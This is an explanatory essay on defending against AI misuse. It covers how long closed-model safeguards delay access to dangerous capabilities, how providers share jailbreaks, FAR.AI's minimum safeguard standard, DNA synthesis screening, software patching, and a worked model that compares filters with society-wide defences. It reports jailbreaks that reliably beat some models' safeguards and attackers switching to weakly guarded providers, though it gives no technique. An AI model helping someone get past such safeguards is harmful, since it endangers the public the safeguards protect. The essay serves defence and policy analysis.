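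Strong safeguards on closed models can still delay easy access to a new capability until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at about four months in 2026, half of CAISI's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An older Epoch estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months depending on the task. These figures all describe general ability, so the lag in a particular field such as virology could be shorter or longer.

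The delay also depends on other closed models. Let *S* be the time until attackers get past the first company's safeguards, *R* the time until a poorly guarded rival has the same capability, and *O* the time until an open-weight model has it. Easy access then begins after

min(*S*, *R*, *O*).

Suppose a well-guarded model gains a dangerous capability in January, a poorly guarded rival matches it in March, and an open-weight model does so in September. If the first company's safeguards hold throughout, they delay attackers by two months. If the rival's safeguards were equally strong, the delay would be eight months, which is much more useful to anyone who has to repair software or prepare hospitals. So when one company improves its safeguards, much of the benefit depends on whether its competitors do the same.

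### Sharing what providers learn

Providers can make switching models less useful to attackers by sharing the weaknesses they find. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks, and FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted copy of its report before publishing. If one company finds a jailbreak and shares it with three others, and all four fix the weakness, the jailbreak stops working on all of their models.

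But companies also have to use the information. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was public, so the model's developer could have read it, yet it still succeeded every time.

Sharing warnings about users could also help. Suppose an attacker divides 100 harmful requests equally between four providers, each of which flags 5% of harmful requests. The chance that at least one provider flags a request is 99.4%, the same as if one provider received all 100. But each provider has only a 72% chance of flagging any of its share, and if one bans the user without telling the rest, the attacker can continue with the other three. If the providers shared warnings, the first confirmed detection could end the whole project.

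Such a system would need safeguards against mistaken reports, which could exclude an innocent customer from every major AI service. It would also depend on companies recognising the same person under different accounts. If one of the four providers barely monitors its users, the attacker can send all 100 requests to that provider.

### A minimum standard

A common standard would directly address the problem of poorly guarded providers. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in its collection should reliably obtain help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences competitors already use, such as filters on requests and answers, probes on the model's activations, and monitors of its reasoning.

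Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet this standard. If they did, the cheapest universal jailbreak among the four models would cost a user of FAR.AI's tools thousands of dollars instead of $58. That would stop many novices but do much less to stop an expert who can adapt to a model's responses, as the six hours spent on GPT-5.5 suggest. FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor and does not claim that a model that meets it is secure.

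Developers might also fix only the published techniques and leave similar ones working. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and plans to revise the standard as methods change, which should reduce this problem. A company with weak safeguards will still need time to improve them. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested took more than a year of repeated work, although later developers can copy much of what has been published.

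The standard is voluntary. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to comply but would not affect developers who don't want government contracts. The weakest-model argument applies here too, because an attacker may need only one sufficiently capable model that doesn't follow the standard.

Open-weight models are the largest gap, since most of the recommended defences are useless once an attacker runs the model privately. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when an advanced model's weights are safe to release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose that developers release the weights only after showing that they can manage the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring companies that host models for others, whether open or closed,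 to monitor for misuse and report it. This would cover a business that offers DeepSeek's model online, but not an attacker who has downloaded a copy.

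## Defences that work whichever AI the attacker used

No AI company can control how an attacker uses a downloaded model at home, but the model's answers do no damage by themselves. The attacker still has to obtain materials, break into a computer or spread a disease, and people outside the AI industry can make each of these harder.

### Reducing harm after a capability has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation, defined as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer world. Refusal training, filters, bans and limits on access do not count as adaptation, because they change what a model will do or who can use it.

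The framework divides the path to harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three stages. *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* makes such use less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the impact if it succeeds.

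Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a city's electricity grid. Countries could agree to track and prosecute such groups together, which might deter some, and grid operators could get better at finding intruders before they strike. The paper classes both measures as avoidance. Defence includes using AI to repair flaws in the grid's software and setting up networks through which operators warn one another. If the power fails anyway, the remedies are backup generators for hospitals, a practised procedure for restarting the grid, and compensation that spreads the cost.

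Avoidance, defence and remedy act one after another, so their effects multiply. Suppose that without them ten groups a year would attack the grid, 40% would succeed, and each success would cut the power for ten days. That makes 40 days without power a year. If avoidance reduces the number of attacks by 30%, defence reduces the success rate by 30%, and remedy shortens each outage by 30%, the total falls to about 14 days. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since the groups that still attack are likely to be the most capable.

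Bernardi and colleagues want more of this work partly because safeguards on models also block useful requests and become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that any particular measure in their examples is worth the money.

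### What the delay is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes a related case against relying on efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. She is replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose keeping terrorists away from dangerous models by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society cannot currently prevent them reliably, but she does not think restricting access indefinitely is the answer.

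Toner reasons that a policy can aim either at the most capable models of the moment or at one fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most capable models need enormous computing clusters, which a government can find and watch. A fixed capability may be very expensive for the first developer to reach, but the cost of copying it then falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

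Toner also criticises opponents of such controls who stop at this point, since the danger remains. She wants society to use the adaptation buffer, a term the UK AI Security Institute also uses, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. Her suggestions include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity. Her strategy still includes limited restrictions, which lengthen the buffer, as well as better forecasts, which start it earlier.

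Buffers are short, and defences take a long time to build. Recent estimates put open-weight models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Toner thought the buffer for one capability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun, because OpenAI had said in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The US government's new rules on DNA orders followed about 20 months later and will not be in full force until October 2027. Defenders who wait for a capability to appear will usually be late, so forecasting may matter more than a few extra months of restricted access.

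Toner admits that her strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the necessary changes might be too hard. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

She also considers the objection that defenders can always use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. She thinks this will partly work in some cases. A better model may speed up vaccine design, for instance, but the vaccine still needs trials and a factory.

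### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to their specification, or print it in their own laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. Screening adds a check before the DNA is made. Software examines the requested sequence for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier verifies that the customer is legitimate. These checks are the same whether the customer got the design from a jailbroken chatbot, a private model or a textbook.

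*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history of this defence, nucleic acid screening, in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. From the mid-2000s, companies could use screening software voluntarily. The US health department issued non-binding guidance on checking orders and customers and on keeping records, as ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening* page explains. A 2024 federal framework tied screening to research funding and, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, let suppliers choose which screening software to use.

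On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

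NIST will use red teams to test the software and the suppliers, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

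The policy covers only people who take federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that don't screen. A later administration can also revise the policy, because it is not a law.

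Two bills in Congress could close this gap. One of them, S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). An open letter of June 2026 also called for mandatory screening, and life scientists and former White House officials were among the signatories (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on rules too (Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Hopkins thinks US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

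Outside experts mostly welcomed the November policy, as 王 reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* article. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder and give biosafety officers much more work.

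It is harder to say how well screening works today. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder, which wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. There appears to be no public measurement of either rate for 2026.

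If 80% of companies screened orders and 90% of those recognised a dangerous sequence, an order placed with a random company would have a 72% chance of being discovered. That chance would be lower if attackers knew which companies were lax, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures that keep attackers unsure. This uncertainty probably deters people more than uncertainty about AI safeguards would, because they can test a chatbot with little expense or personal risk, while a flagged DNA order may lead to a visit from the FBI.

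Screening software also needs constant maintenance. In October 2025 a study in *Science* reported a gap in the software that suppliers use. The researchers did not show that the sequences it missed would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The article also points out that somebody has to pay for regular updates and make sure that suppliers install them.

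### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

In cybersecurity, the closest equivalent is to remove the flaws an attacker would use. AI makes this easier because owners can find flaws first, using the same models that intruders would use. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to partners and open-source developers gave them this kind of head start.

Bengio and colleagues mention several other efforts. Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. In the AI Cyber Challenge, leading AI companies work with the US government on systems that secure critical software. TRACTOR, a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to translate old programs from the language C into Rust. C lets a program read or write memory that it should not touch. Many serious attacks depend on such mistakes,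 most of which Rust prevents.

TRACTOR is particularly relevant to surprise attacks because a successful translation removes most flaws of the type it targets, including those nobody knows about, whereas repairing flaws one at a time fixes only those somebody has found. However, rewriting old software is slow, and the new version has to do everything the old one did.

The number of repaired flaws is a poor measure of safety without some idea of how many remain. If a program has 100 serious flaws and defenders repair 90, an attacker who independently finds one of the original 100 has a 10% chance that it still works. An attacker who finds ten has about a 65% chance that at least one still works. Defenders may do better in practice, because some flaws are easier to find than others. If they search first with a model at least as good as the attacker's, they will probably find most of the flaws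 the attacker would find.

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. With a model like Mythos Preview, they may now need hours rather than weeks to exploit that flaw. If half of the remaining unpatched machines are patched every ten days, an attacker who needs three weeks to build an attack will find 23% of machines unpatched, while one who needs 12 hours will find 97% unpatched. To reduce that 97% to 23%, defenders would have to halve the number of unpatched machines about every six hours.

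Automatic updates can approach that speed on phones and laptops. They work less well in a hospital or a power station, where staff may have to test an update before they trust it, or wait for planned maintenance before they restart a machine. Some equipment runs software that its maker no longer supports, so there is no update to install. AI can help people find flaws and write repairs faster, but much of the remaining delay comes from these practical constraints.

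For machines that stay exposed, the best protection may be to limit what an intruder can do. Bengio and colleagues list dividing a network into separate parts, shutting down infected systems automatically, and keeping backups offline so an organisation can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. These measures work against flaws nobody has found yet. They also act at machine speed if set up in advance, which matters when criminals can move through a network in under half an hour.

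### How these defences cope with surprise

DNA screening and software repair are in place before an attack and work without identifying the attacker. Someone who rehearsed in secret and asked an AI system only one question still has to order DNA or find an unrepaired software flaw. Screeners check a customer's first order as carefully as the hundredth, and a repaired flaw is closed to intelligence services as well as novices.

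Defenders still have to know something about the harm. A DNA screener needs a good account of which sequences are dangerous, and programmers can fix only the flaws, or types of flaw, that they know about. US policy on DNA has been moving to reduce this dependence. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that the 2024 framework was due to change its test in October 2026, from whether a sequence resembles something on a government list to what the sequence does. Ram also complained that suppliers still lacked the guidance they needed less than two weeks before the deadline. The November policy then replaced the framework and told NIST to maintain both a list and an algorithm for identifying dangerous sequences.

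Remedies need the least foresight. A hospital's backup generator works whether a hacker, a storm or a faulty transformer caused the power cut. In biology, 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. But remedies begin only after some harm has occurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as most important where prevention is difficult, but also notes that preparing for unknown incidents is hard.

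Each of the two defences examined here works against only one kind of harm, DNA screening against pathogens and software repair against hacking. An AI company can retrain its classifiers for a new kind of weapon, perhaps within weeks, but the US took more than twenty years after the first synthetic poliovirus to adopt a screening policy with real penalties. An attacker who finds one kind of attack too difficult may also switch to another that society has neglected.

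Estimates of how much protection these measures give rest largely on judgement. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested, and they found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms. Their examples come from earlier disasters, and some show how problems elsewhere can make a defence fail. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Tests of a single hospital or power company could easily miss problems like this.

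Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. NIST's red teams can place test orders with DNA suppliers, and researchers can count how many machines have installed a patch within a week of its release. Counting the attacks a defence has prevented is much harder, because people who abandon an attack rarely disclose it.

Funding is also short. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how much of that will go to resilience. They attribute the shortage to the fact that the benefits of protection extend beyond those who pay for it. A hospital that secures its network also protects its suppliers and patients but pays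 the whole bill, so it will tend to spend less than would be best for everyone.

### A hundred attempts

An invented example helps to compare this kind of defence with better safeguards on one AI system. Suppose attackers attempt 100 serious attacks in a year. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time with AI help and 1% without it. In 40 of the attempts, the attackers use a provider whose safeguards block 90% of them. In the other 60, they use models with no safeguards.

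The provider blocks 36 of its 40 attackers, who carry on without AI and succeed 0.36 times on average. The four who get through succeed 0.4 times, and the 60 with unguarded models succeed 6 times. That makes 6.76 expected successes. In general, if *g* is the share of attempts that go through the guarded provider and *b* is the share of those that it blocks, the expected number is

100 × (0.10 − 0.09 × *g* × *b*).

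The provider could improve its safeguards until they block 99%. Alternatively, a society-wide measure could halve every attacker's success rate, with or without AI. The table shows both options, and repeats the calculation for a world in which all 100 attackers must use the guarded provider.

| Defences | 40 attempts use the guarded provider | All 100 attempts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider blocks 90% | 6.76 | 1.90 |
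| Provider blocks 99% | 6.44 | 1.09 |
| Provider blocks 90%, all success rates halved | 3.38 | 0.95 |

As long as most attackers have an unguarded alternative, even a large improvement at one provider changes little. Letting through one attacker in 100 instead of one in ten prevents only 0.32 successes. Even a perfect filter would prevent only 0.36, because it wouldn't affect the other 60 attempts. A society-wide measure could match the better filter by lowering success rates by only about 5%. When every attacker has to use the guarded provider, the better filter is nearly as good as halving all the success rates.

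Moving all the attackers to the guarded provider produces the largest single gain in the table, reducing expected successes from 6.76 to 1.9 without a better filter. A minimum standard for all providers would achieve part of that reduction, but open-weight models would prevent it from achieving all of it.

The example assumes that attackers never change their plans. If everyone the provider blocked switched to an unguarded model, there would be ten successes however good the filter was, and halving the success rates would prevent five of them. The block rate is also an average. A provider that blocks 99% of novices may block very few members of a well-funded group, who are the attackers most likely to succeed. The example also counts all successes as equally harmful, so it leaves out the benefit of remedies such as vaccines and backups, which reduce the damage from a successful attack. In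 the risk formula from the safety case, these remedies would lower the expected damage *D*.

The table's most important omission is cost. If the better filter costs $10 million a year, it prevents attacks in the first world at about $31 million each, and halving the success rates is better value at any price up to about $104 million a year. In the second world, the filter prevents attacks at about $12 million each, and halving the success rates is better value only if it costs less than $11.7 million a year. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures. Securing a country's hospitals or screening the world's DNA orders could cost many times more than improving one company's classifiers, but it would also protect people against attackers who use no AI.

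A society-wide measure can also take longer, because it may need laws, new equipment and the cooperation of thousands of organisations, while a provider can often improve a filter by itself within months. If the filter takes effect at once and the halving takes three years, the filter will have prevented about one attack in the first world before the society-wide measure prevents any. The society-wide measure would overtake its total about four months later.
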